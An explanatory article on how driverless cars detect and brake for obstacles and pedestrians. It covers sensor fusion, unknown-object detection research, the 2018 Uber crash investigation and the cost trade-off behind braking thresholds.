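# Judging driverless cars by how they avoid obstacles and pedestrians

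## Why driverless cars are judged by how they avoid things

In a driverless car, software and sensors do all the driving. Most people who encounter one see a robotaxi, a taxi that passengers summon by phone and that has nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, was running nearly 500,000 rides a week in ten cities when its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, spoke to Cheeky Pint in *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*.

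People judge driverless cars largely by what the cars do near a pedestrian, a dog or a box in the road, because few people will ever witness a serious crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag over seven months, during which Waymo's driverless cars probably covered more than 100 million miles. That is about one such crash for every 1.3 million miles. A commuter riding ten miles a day would need some 350 years to travel that far, but would feel the car brake several times on most trips. The car can err by braking when it doesn't need to or failing to brake when it does, and a setting that reduces one error tends to increase the other.

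The same stop can look very different to a passenger, another driver and an engineer. In early March 2026, a Waymo was carrying a passenger towards a highway in Miami when construction brought it to the edge of its geofence, the digital boundary around the area where the company lets it drive. The passenger wrote on Reddit that the car "abruptly slammed on its brakes" and stopped diagonally across the on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, until a tow truck removed it, and several drivers had to swerve around it. Nobody on the road could see the boundary, so the passenger experienced violent braking on an open road, and the drivers coming up the ramp met a car stopped where no car should be. An engineer with the car's records could conclude that it respected its operating limit but stopped in a terrible place, which would put the fault in the routing or the stopping rule rather than the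 sensors. Waymo told the Miami New Times that the episode fell short of its standards.

### Who is driving

Much public argument about braking confuses systems that have little else in common. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies these systems by how much of the driving the human still does.

| SAE level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human; the car may warn or brake for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
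| 1 | The human, with continuous help on either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The car steers and controls speed while the human supervises constantly | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The car, in set conditions, until it alerts the human to take over | Some motorway traffic-jam systems |
| 4 | The car, in set conditions, with no human expected to take over | Waymo and Zoox robotaxis |
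| 5 | The car, anywhere a person could drive | None in service |

Three kinds of system matter most for judging avoidance. An *automated driving system* does all the driving within set conditions, with no human standing by to correct it; in robotaxis that means Level 4. *Driver assistance* steers and brakes while a human must supervise, so a crash into a visible obstacle usually means both the software and the supervisor failed. *Automatic emergency braking* brakes at the last moment when a collision looks imminent, whoever is driving. Its failure in a privately owned car is poor evidence about a robotaxi, which should have begun slowing much earlier.

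Product names have added to the confusion between driver assistance and self-driving. Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Tesla sold a feature called Full Self-Driving that required a human ready to take control at any moment, and added the word "Supervised" only in early 2024. The confusion also affects safety figures. Tesla reported about 2.9 million miles between major collisions for the supervised system, which measures the software and an attentive human together, while Waymo's figures measure software alone.

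Four companies supply most of the American evidence. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and is now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It lists about 271 million miles with no human in the driver's seat through June 2026, across Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Amazon's Zoox recalled all its vehicles in July 2026 after one had trouble in heavy smoke at a fire scene. It has since returned to the road, with paid rides in Las Vegas and free ones in San Francisco, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Tesla mainly sells driver assistance to car owners, but it opened a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board and was expanding the service by September 2026, as Hively (2026) noted in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*.

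Two crashes were enough to lower public confidence and end the driverless car programmes of Uber and Cruise, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Both involved how a car behaved around one person in the road. In 2018, a pedestrian died under an Uber test vehicle. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was once Waymo's main competitor, no longer operates.

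### From sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi. Cameras record her image, lidar times laser pulses that bounce back from her, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Software combines these signals and tracks her as a single object with a position, a speed and a class, in this case "pedestrian". Some objects get no class because the sensors detect something solid that the software cannot match to any known type. Prediction software then estimates where she may be over the next few seconds, and planning software chooses a path and speed that keep clear of those places, allowing for the car's own speed, other traffic and the grip of the road. If the car needs to slow down, the computer sends an electronic command to the brakes, where anti-lock and stability systems keep the wheels from skidding, as BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers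 Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes.

Companies build this chain differently, which affects how well anyone can explain a stop afterwards. Miller reports that Waymo trains its neural networks together but keeps perception and planning distinct, so engineers can tell whether a mistake came from perception or planning. Tesla's design uses a neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. Miller argues that when such a car brakes, nobody can be certain whether a red light, a pedestrian or an irrelevant visual pattern caused it.

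### Two errors

*Needless braking* is braking when no hazard warrants it. Engineers call it a false positive, and drivers call it phantom braking. A *missed obstacle*, or false negative, is a real hazard for which the car brakes too late, too little or not at all. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has recorded both. In a March 2025 recall notice, Zoox told the agency that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously" and may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision", in each case braking harder than necessary. The first phrase seems to describe a fault in choosing a response, and the second a fault in prediction. Missed obstacles appear in NHTSA's investigation of Waymo, which listed collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles.

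The definitions are based on what is on the road, regardless of why the software acted as it did. By that standard, the Miami car braked needlessly even if all its software worked as intended.

A stop alone is not enough to show which error a driverless car made, or whether it made one. In February, a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco turned left and stopped abruptly, and a car behind ran into it (NHTSA, 2026). In July, a Zoox carrying a passenger in Austin also stopped and a car behind ran into it, but the crash report adds that a pedestrian with a leashed dog was entering the crosswalk (NHTSA, 2026). Without that detail, the two accounts would be hard to tell apart. The San Francisco stop could equally have been a response to a child running out or a false alarm.

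Sometimes a driverless car reacts to a real hazard that other drivers can't see. One Waymo started moving when the light turned green, then paused short of the intersection because it had detected a siren; an emergency vehicle had just crossed. The car behind hit it as it set off again, according to a report Waymo filed with NHTSA. In another crash, Waymo said the car had stopped because of the "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", but Understanding AI suspects there was no such vehicle. A driver behind either car would have seen a robotaxi hesitate for no visible reason.

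A car that detects a pedestrian late has less distance left and must brake harder, so a passenger may credit quick reactions for a hard stop that slow detection caused. Finding the cause requires a record of what was in the road and when the sensors first detected it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of a person, shown in a rider's willingness to get in or a parent's willingness to step off the kerb in front of the car. Trustworthiness is how competently and reliably the system drives. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn an AI system's limits, makes this distinction and warns against treating a high average level of trust as the goal. People should instead have what researchers call calibrated trust, which means relying on a system in the conditions where it performs well and holding back where it does not.

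*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out the stricter condition from research on automation, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. The usual test is to make a tool better or worse and measure whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly. Nobody would degrade a city's robotaxis to run this test, but it works as a thought experiment. If a software update doubled the number of missed obstacles, most riders would not notice, because serious crashes are so rare, and they would have no reason to take fewer rides.

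Riders do notice how a car drives. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) describes how people infer ability from smooth control, goodwill from generous spacing, and respect for the rules from proper signalling. The paper is about trucks that follow a human-driven leader, but its account fits taxis well enough. Judging by feel can mislead riders, though, because a car that overlooks every object in the road rides smoothly until it reaches one it needed to avoid. Stopping sharply for a cyclist the passenger never saw also makes the ride feel worse, even though the car has driven better.

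A passenger's behaviour can show strong trust in a driverless car without showing that the trust is warranted. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reported that Austin recorded 99 "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Most of the sleepers did not need to go to hospital. A sleeping passenger relies on the car for the whole journey, but would probably sleep as soundly in a less reliable car that drove as gently. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) similarly argues that if nobody understands a system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it entirely, even if it is perfectly safe.

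People's trust in a driverless car matches its performance more closely when they can learn what the car was responding to and see the outcome across many encounters. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) uses the term "learned trust" for the part of trust that changes with experience, as distinct from the parts that depend on a person's general disposition and the demands of the moment. Seeing a robotaxi stop can correct someone's beliefs about it only if they learn why it stopped, and most people around the car never find out.

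### Who judges, and what each can see

Riders are the best source on how uncomfortable a ride was, but a poor source on the cause, because they only feel the deceleration and see what the windows and in-car screen show them. The official form for the Austin crash records property damage and no injuries, but the passenger reported feeling "dazed" and asked for emergency services.

The driver behind has a worse view because the robotaxi blocks the road ahead. In one report to NHTSA, a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian who had stepped out from between parked cars, and the driver following it pulled around to the left and scraped one of its sensors. It is unclear from the report whether that driver had seen the pedestrian.

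Pedestrians know how close a car came but not what it would have done next. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Ben Fisher's two-year-old daughter fell while they were crossing a San Francisco street, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Fisher described a near miss, while Waymo maintained that the car would not have hit her. Both can be sincere, since Fisher was judging the distance and Waymo was judging a trajectory that only it could reconstruct.

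Companies have the most complete records, including sensor data and video, and they can replay an event with the software making different choices. Waymo (2016) published an early example, in which a human test driver had braked hard at a crosswalk with another car close behind. The replay indicated that the software would also have stopped short of the crosswalk, but would have braked slightly less hard and used a little more road, leaving the car behind more room. Waymo acknowledged that it could not know whether this would have prevented a collision. Companies also choose what to release. In January 2026, a street-outreach worker in San Francisco claimed that a Zoox had hit his hand, and the company answered that its own cameras showed no contact (SFist, *man claims self driving zoox smashed his hand*, 2026).

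Regulators can obtain more information about crashes than the public can. NHTSA receives crash reports under a federal order and can open defect investigations, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) maps the paths of the car and the child in a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important from the public versions of its crash reports, including the description of what happened.

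Independent researchers need mileage as well as crash counts to calculate crash rates. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), which covered an IIHS study. The IIHS researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes. For other companies, outsiders work from incomplete data. The news site Electrek used Tesla's roughly 800,000 paid robotaxi miles to estimate one crash every 57,000 miles, a figure that Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cited in early 2026.

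Campaigners and critics mostly rely on news stories, bystanders' videos and the unredacted parts of crash reports, but they can still reach the people who write the rules. Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know" and criticized the "wide-eyed boosters" who promise that driverless cars will transform road safety. Oregon's legislature has a copy of the article on file.

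## How a car handles an object it cannot identify

Drivers regularly encounter unexpected objects in the road. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. A human driver can steer around a mattress without first identifying it. Much driving software first assigns the object a type, which influences where the software expects the object to go and whether the car avoids it.

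### From sensor readings to a predicted path

Suppose an armchair has fallen off a truck and is lying in the lane ahead. A lidar pulse takes a third of a microsecond to reach the chair and return. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the pulse travelled 100 metres and the chair is 50 metres away. Thousands of such pulses produce a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness.

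A detector, usually a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled, assigns each point or group of points a class from a fixed list, which can be short. Researchers who train on SemanticKITTI, a widely used public dataset, normally work with 19 classes, such as car, person, road and fence. This kind of detector is called closed-set because it must choose one of its known classes even when none of them fits. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a closed-set lidar model that labelled an armchair on the road as "road". This is among the worst possible errors, because the car is supposed to drive on the road.

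A tracker then links detections over time. If the new sweep contains an object close to where one stood a tenth of a second ago, the tracker treats them as the same object and calculates its speed and heading from the change in position. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran published detection and tracking software on recorded drives and found that it sometimes tracked objects that did not exist and missed real ones. In one recording, the software tracked a phantom object for 19 seconds, 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 8 metres per second. Avoiding it would have required only gentle braking at any one moment, but would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total. In another, the software missed a real vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. Between 65% and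 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a serious one, so the number of errors is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. No planner was reacting to the mistakes in these tests, so a car that was really driving might have recovered from some of them.

The software relies heavily on an object's class to predict how it will move. A car in the next lane will probably continue along it, a pedestrian at the kerb may step off, and a traffic cone will stay put. If an object has no class, the software has to rely on its observed motion or assume that it will not move. If the software assumes that something that is walking is stationary, the planner may not detect a conflict until the object is already in the car's lane.

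### What each sensor can tell about an unnamed object

Lidar measures the distance to a surface whatever the surface belongs to, so it picks up an armchair's shape even if the software has no name for it. The difficulty is that objects return few points. Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads and drove past them at up to 50 km/h with a 128-beam lidar. A typical object was less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 points on average. The number of points falls with distance because the beams spread apart.

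Lidar can also detect surfaces that are not there. A very reflective sign can scatter so much light that the sign appears larger than it is, an effect called blooming. A pulse may bounce off two surfaces before returning, so the software places a point at the wrong distance.

Radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, using the shift in frequency of the returning wave. It works over long distances and through fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the self-driving company Waabi, measured how much each sensor helped the company's software locate vehicles more than 200 metres ahead. The software's average precision was 42.6 with all three sensors, 42.2 without cameras and 34.5 without radar. (Average precision combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are right, and 100 is perfect.)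 Radar would probably help less with a foam mattress, which reflects radio waves less well than a vehicle does.

Cameras record colour, texture and writing, and they have much finer resolution than lidar. They can pick out a low object that barely stands out from the road in lidar data. When Sykora and colleagues looked for unexpected objects in the STU recordings, a method that judged height from lidar alone found 63% of the obstacle points. A method that estimated depth and surface angles from camera images found 76%, and a combination found 80%. However, cameras do not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it by comparing images taken from different positions or at different moments, or by using a network trained to estimate distance from images.

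### The dispute over driving with cameras alone

Tesla has argued since 2016 that a car can drive itself using only cameras and enough computing power. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" at a company event in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reminded the audience that they had driven there using their eyes and brains. Engineers design signs, signals and lane markings for people to look at, so Karpathy argued that the information a car needs is visual. He considered lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress.

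Miller also describes the economic side of the argument. In 2019, Tesla's sensors and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car, while a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 worth. Tesla could therefore sell many cars and collect recordings from all of them. It had more than a billion miles of data at the time, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. If the way to handle strange objects is to train on many of them, the company with the most cars has an advantage.

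Miller's main objection is that no collection of examples will cover everything. A network may misclassify or miss a fallen tree or an oddly shaped truck because it trained on too few like them, whereas a lidar pulse bounces off the tree regardless. Cameras also struggle in glare and darkness. When a stopped car comes into view over the crest of a hill, lidar can measure its distance immediately, but a camera system may need several frames to estimate it. On the comparison with people, Miller points out that drivers also use hearing and their sense of motion, and still crash a lot.

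The disagreement is about whether a network trained on enough images can learn to tell if an object is solid and how far away it is, even when the object is unlike anything in those images. The result from Sykora and colleagues somewhat supports Tesla's side, because the image method found more obstacle points than the lidar method did. But the STU recordings come from clear daytime conditions, which suit cameras best.

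Adding sensors does not guarantee better results. In *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), adding cameras to a lidar network raised its score for recognizing known classes by 13.5 points on ordinary scenes but lowered it by 2.7 points on new scenes that also contained unknown objects. The combined network was also worse at separating unknown objects from known ones under all five scoring methods tested. Another network gained slightly from cameras in both kinds of scene. The first network's drop on new scenes suggests that a network can learn to depend on how familiar places look. The researchers did not test a camera-only system, so the results do not show that cameras alone would have done better.

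The cost argument has weakened. Miller puts early automotive lidars at upwards of $75,000 in 2007 and later ones at around $500 in volume by 2020. Tesla itself brought back radar in some cars after removing it. Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance to many carmakers, is building a robotaxi with two systems that run in parallel, one using cameras and the other using lidar and radar. Each can drive the car alone, so the car would miss an object altogether only if both systems missed it.

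### Detecting an object without naming it

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each one contains something, without needing a list of object classes. If a lidar pulse comes back from 30 metres away, the cells it crossed before that point were empty when it passed. The cell at 30 metres contains a surface, and the pulse gives no information about the cells behind it. The cells that pulses have crossed are free space, and the car can plan a path through them.

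Each new sweep updates the odds that a cell is occupied. Suppose engineers decide that one return from a cell should raise its probability of being occupied from 50% to 70%, and that one pulse passing through should lower it from 50% to 40%. A return then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If a cell starts at even odds and gives a return in three consecutive sweeps, its odds become 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7, which is a probability of 12.7/13.7, or 93%. The car can therefore stop for an object, such as an armchair, without any data about that kind of object.

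Newer systems replace the fixed arithmetic with a neural network. Sykora and colleagues train theirs with the same reasoning about rays, counting the stretch between the sensor and a return as empty and a short stretch just behind the return as occupied, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The network learns to estimate occupancy at any point in space, both now and a short time into the future, so it can forecast where a moving object will be without classifying it.

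The road also reflects lidar, so the software still has to separate drivable surfaces from obstacles. One common method divides the scan into patches, fits a flat plane to the ground in each patch and measures how far each point rises above it. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, such methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

Open-set detection keeps the list of classes but adds a score for how poorly an object fits all of them, and labels anything above a threshold "unknown". Early versions based the score on the network's own uncertainty, which works badly because networks are often confident when they are wrong. In the STU tests, models tended to classify strange objects as familiar ones with high confidence. Models that search an image for whatever a user describes also perform poorly. Even when Sykora and colleagues supplied the name of the object in the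 road, the best of these models found only about 60% of the obstacle points.

Results have improved quickly since 2025. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an early baseline that found 17.7% of the unknown objects in the STU validation recordings, with an average precision of 6.94. By April 2026, Li and colleagues had reached an average precision of 61.31 on the separate STU test set, more than ten times the previous best on that set. They took ordinary lidar scans, raised random patches of road into smooth lumps and trained the network to flag the lumps as unknown. The lumps resemble no particular object, so the network could not just memorize a few types of debris.

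Sykora and colleagues reported an average precision of 81.6 on STU after training their system on a different dataset. They used recordings other than those in the test set, so the two figures cannot be used to tell which method is better. Their system found 71% of the obstacle points at the threshold they chose.

DriveOSS, published in October 2026, is a harder test. Yan and colleagues recorded 52 scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, with objects such as ladders, shopping carts and rubbish bags on or beside the road. When they set the best method to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 32.66% of the points on known things, such as road and buildings. The test scans contain an average of about 308 points on unknown objects. In a scan that also had 100,000 points on known things, the method would correctly flag about 290 points and wrongly flag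 more than 32,000, so fewer than one flagged point in a hundred would be right.

A car that braked for every flagged point would never move. Real systems can discard many false points by checking whether they form a solid shape and persist over several sweeps. The DriveOSS benchmark judges each sweep separately, so it does not make these checks. It also did not test Li and colleagues' method. Commercial robotaxis train on far more data than these academic models, so the error rates are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of what Waymo's cars would do.

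All of these tests measure detection, but a car can detect an object and still respond badly. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests the response in a simulator by blocking the road with arbitrary objects and comparing how the system responds to them with how it responds to familiar obstructions, such as parked cars or roadworks. A system that avoids only the familiar obstructions has not learned to handle blocked roads in general.

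### Where class-free detection fails

Droplets in the steam rising from a manhole reflect lidar pulses, so an occupancy grid may show a wall across the lane. Radar mostly passes through the droplets, so a car that gives weight to radar can classify the lane as clear. However, a person could be standing in the steam, and radar is poor at picking out a person standing still.

A plastic bag causes a different problem. The grid correctly shows that something is there, but the car could safely drive through the bag. Neither lidar nor cameras measure weight, and an empty cardboard box looks the same as one full of bricks. To ignore the bag, the software needs to identify it as a bag, so it still depends on classification. Mistaking a rock for a bag would be much worse than slowing for a bag, so a cautious designer would require very strong evidence before letting the car drive on.

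Shadows rarely affect lidar, which supplies its own light and measures the same flat road in sun or shade. A system that infers shape from camera images can mistake the edge of a shadow for a kerb or a hole. Lidar pulses cannot reach the space behind a parked van, so the grid marks the cells there as unknown. Engineers must decide whether the car should treat those cells as empty, slow down for them or assume that someone may be standing there.

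A lidar can miss a thin chain across a driveway because the chain can fall between its beams. If the beams are 0.35 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 30 centimetres at 50 metres, many times the thickness of a chain. Suppose pulses strike the chain in one sweep and pass through its cell in the next three. With the numbers used earlier, the odds that the cell is occupied are 2.33 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.69, which is a probability of 41%. The cell would be rated as probably empty even though the chain is there. The estimate would improve as the car came closer and more pulses hit the chain, but by then the car would have less room to stop.

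Flat debris can be lower than the cut-off height the software uses to separate obstacles from the ground. With a cut-off of 15 centimetres, the software treats a plank 10 centimetres thick as road. Lowering the cut-off to 5 centimetres would catch the plank, but the software would also flag speed humps, uneven tarmac and errors in the plane it fits to the road. Cameras can help, because a plank often differs from the road in colour or texture.

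### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Before the 2018 Uber crash, the car's software detected a pedestrian in good time but kept changing how it classified her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat.

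| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, outside the car's path | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
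| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Found steering around it no longer possible; began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
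| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. It was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, but it is unclear from the records whether it began slowing before the operator took over. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her tracking history. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after most of the changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build a new history, it assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle there, travelling along the lane. It had no such goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the person's movement if it classified them consistently. If it had kept her earlier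 positions when her class changed, they would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The crash is also relevant to the dispute over sensors. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before, but she appeared in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the street brighter than the video suggests, and a modern camera would probably do better. The radar and lidar gave the software more than three extra seconds, but it didn't use them well because of how it handled her classification and tracking history.

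### Why the car did not brake

Uber had built the delay into the software because it was worried about false alarms. The software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration of gravity) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

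The software then applied a second rule. If braking within its limits could still prevent a collision, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay can be reasonable in a system that still produces many false alarms, but concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

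Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have acted separately, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model of car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

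### What the NTSB found to be the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

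The NTSB named Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor in the crash. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests and had no effective way to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Its fleet had driven the route some 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had met people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB therefore considered such crossings a risk that Uber should have anticipated.

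The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently. The finding about the operator reflects the design of Uber's test, which relied on the operator as the main protection against the software's known limitations, and does not mean that the software performed acceptably.

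Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car has to decide whether to brake when an object is much farther away and has returned far fewer lidar points.

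## The braking threshold and the cost of each error

Uber added its one-second delay because its software raised too many false alarms, and it accepted a slower response to real hazards. Every developer of a driverless car makes a similar choice. The software is never certain that an object is solid and in the way, so engineers have to decide how likely a hazard must be before the car brakes for it.

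### The rule for when to brake

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real. If the car brakes and the road is clear, the result is a needless stop, with a cost of C_FP (FP for false positive). If the car carries on and the hazard is real, the result is a missed obstacle, with a cost of C_FN (FN for false negative). The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × C_FN. Braking is the cheaper choice when

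p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The braking threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even for an object that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. The same rule applies to any yes-or-no decision in which one error is worse than the other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it for decisions about how to offer donated kidneys to patients.

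Nobody can measure the ratio of 1,000 to 1 directly, because it compares injuries with jolts and delays. But every threshold implies a ratio, even if the engineers didn't have one in mind. For example, braking only when p exceeds 2% implies that a missed obstacle is 49 times as bad as a needless stop.

The formula also assumes that braking prevents the crash. When braking can only make a crash less severe, C_FN should be the harm that braking would prevent. Uber's software withheld hard braking once a crash was unavoidable, which amounted to setting that harm at zero.

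The rule also depends on an accurate p. If the software assigns a probability of 0.01% to objects that are real hazards 1% of the time, the car will drive into some of them even if the threshold is correct.

### What raises the cost of stopping

A needless hard stop at 15 mph on an empty street jolts the passenger, but the same stop at 40 mph with another car two lengths behind could cause a crash. If the car behind makes a needless stop 20 times as bad, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 20/1,020, or about 2%. An object with a 1% chance of being a real hazard would then justify braking on the empty street but not in front of the other car.

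Higher speed makes a needless stop more dangerous, because the driver behind covers more ground before reacting and hits harder. It also makes a missed obstacle more dangerous. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, treated crashes between cars as serious above 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and minor below it, so the same failure to detect a hazard had very different results at different speeds. Speed alone therefore does not determine whether the braking threshold should be higher or lower. In dense motorway traffic, the harm from a needless stop may rise faster with speed than the harm from a miss. On an empty road at night, higher speed mainly increases the harm from a miss.

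Some hazards also resolve themselves, for example when a braking car ahead speeds up again. C_FN is therefore an average over all misses, including those that end without a crash.

Needless braking can cause a crash even when no car is following. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a driverless car crossing an intersection without traffic lights and fed it false information about other vehicles. Across 18,356 runs, missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, phantom vehicles by 2.2 and delayed information by 1.8. The simulated car timed its crossing to fit a gap in the traffic, so a phantom could lead it to choose a worse gap. The researchers counted collisions without grading their severity, so their results don't show how much more harm one kind of error does than another.

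### Why most alarms can be false

Real hazards are rare among the things a car detects. Suppose one detection in 10,000 is a real hazard, and the software flags 99% of real hazards and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects. Out of a million detections, 100 are real hazards and 999,900 are harmless. The software flags 99 of the hazards and 9,999 of the harmless objects, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

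If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a 1% chance of a real hazard is still ten times the braking threshold. The car would brake at every such alarm and make about 100 needless stops for each justified one. Few passengers would keep using such a car, which suggests that the ratio leaves out some of the drawbacks of stopping. When another vehicle is following closely, the threshold is 2%, so the same alarm would not justify a hard stop.

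For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, roughly the rate at which real hazards occur. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common hazards are.

Road conditions can change the mix of errors even when the software stays the same. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system that uses a camera to check radar detections. At the chosen setting, the camera confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles, and 66.4% of its confirmations were right. In the evening only 26.9% were right, because street lighting and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. Raising the threshold enough to remove most of these false confirmations made the system miss too many real obstacles.

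### Measuring how urgent a hazard is

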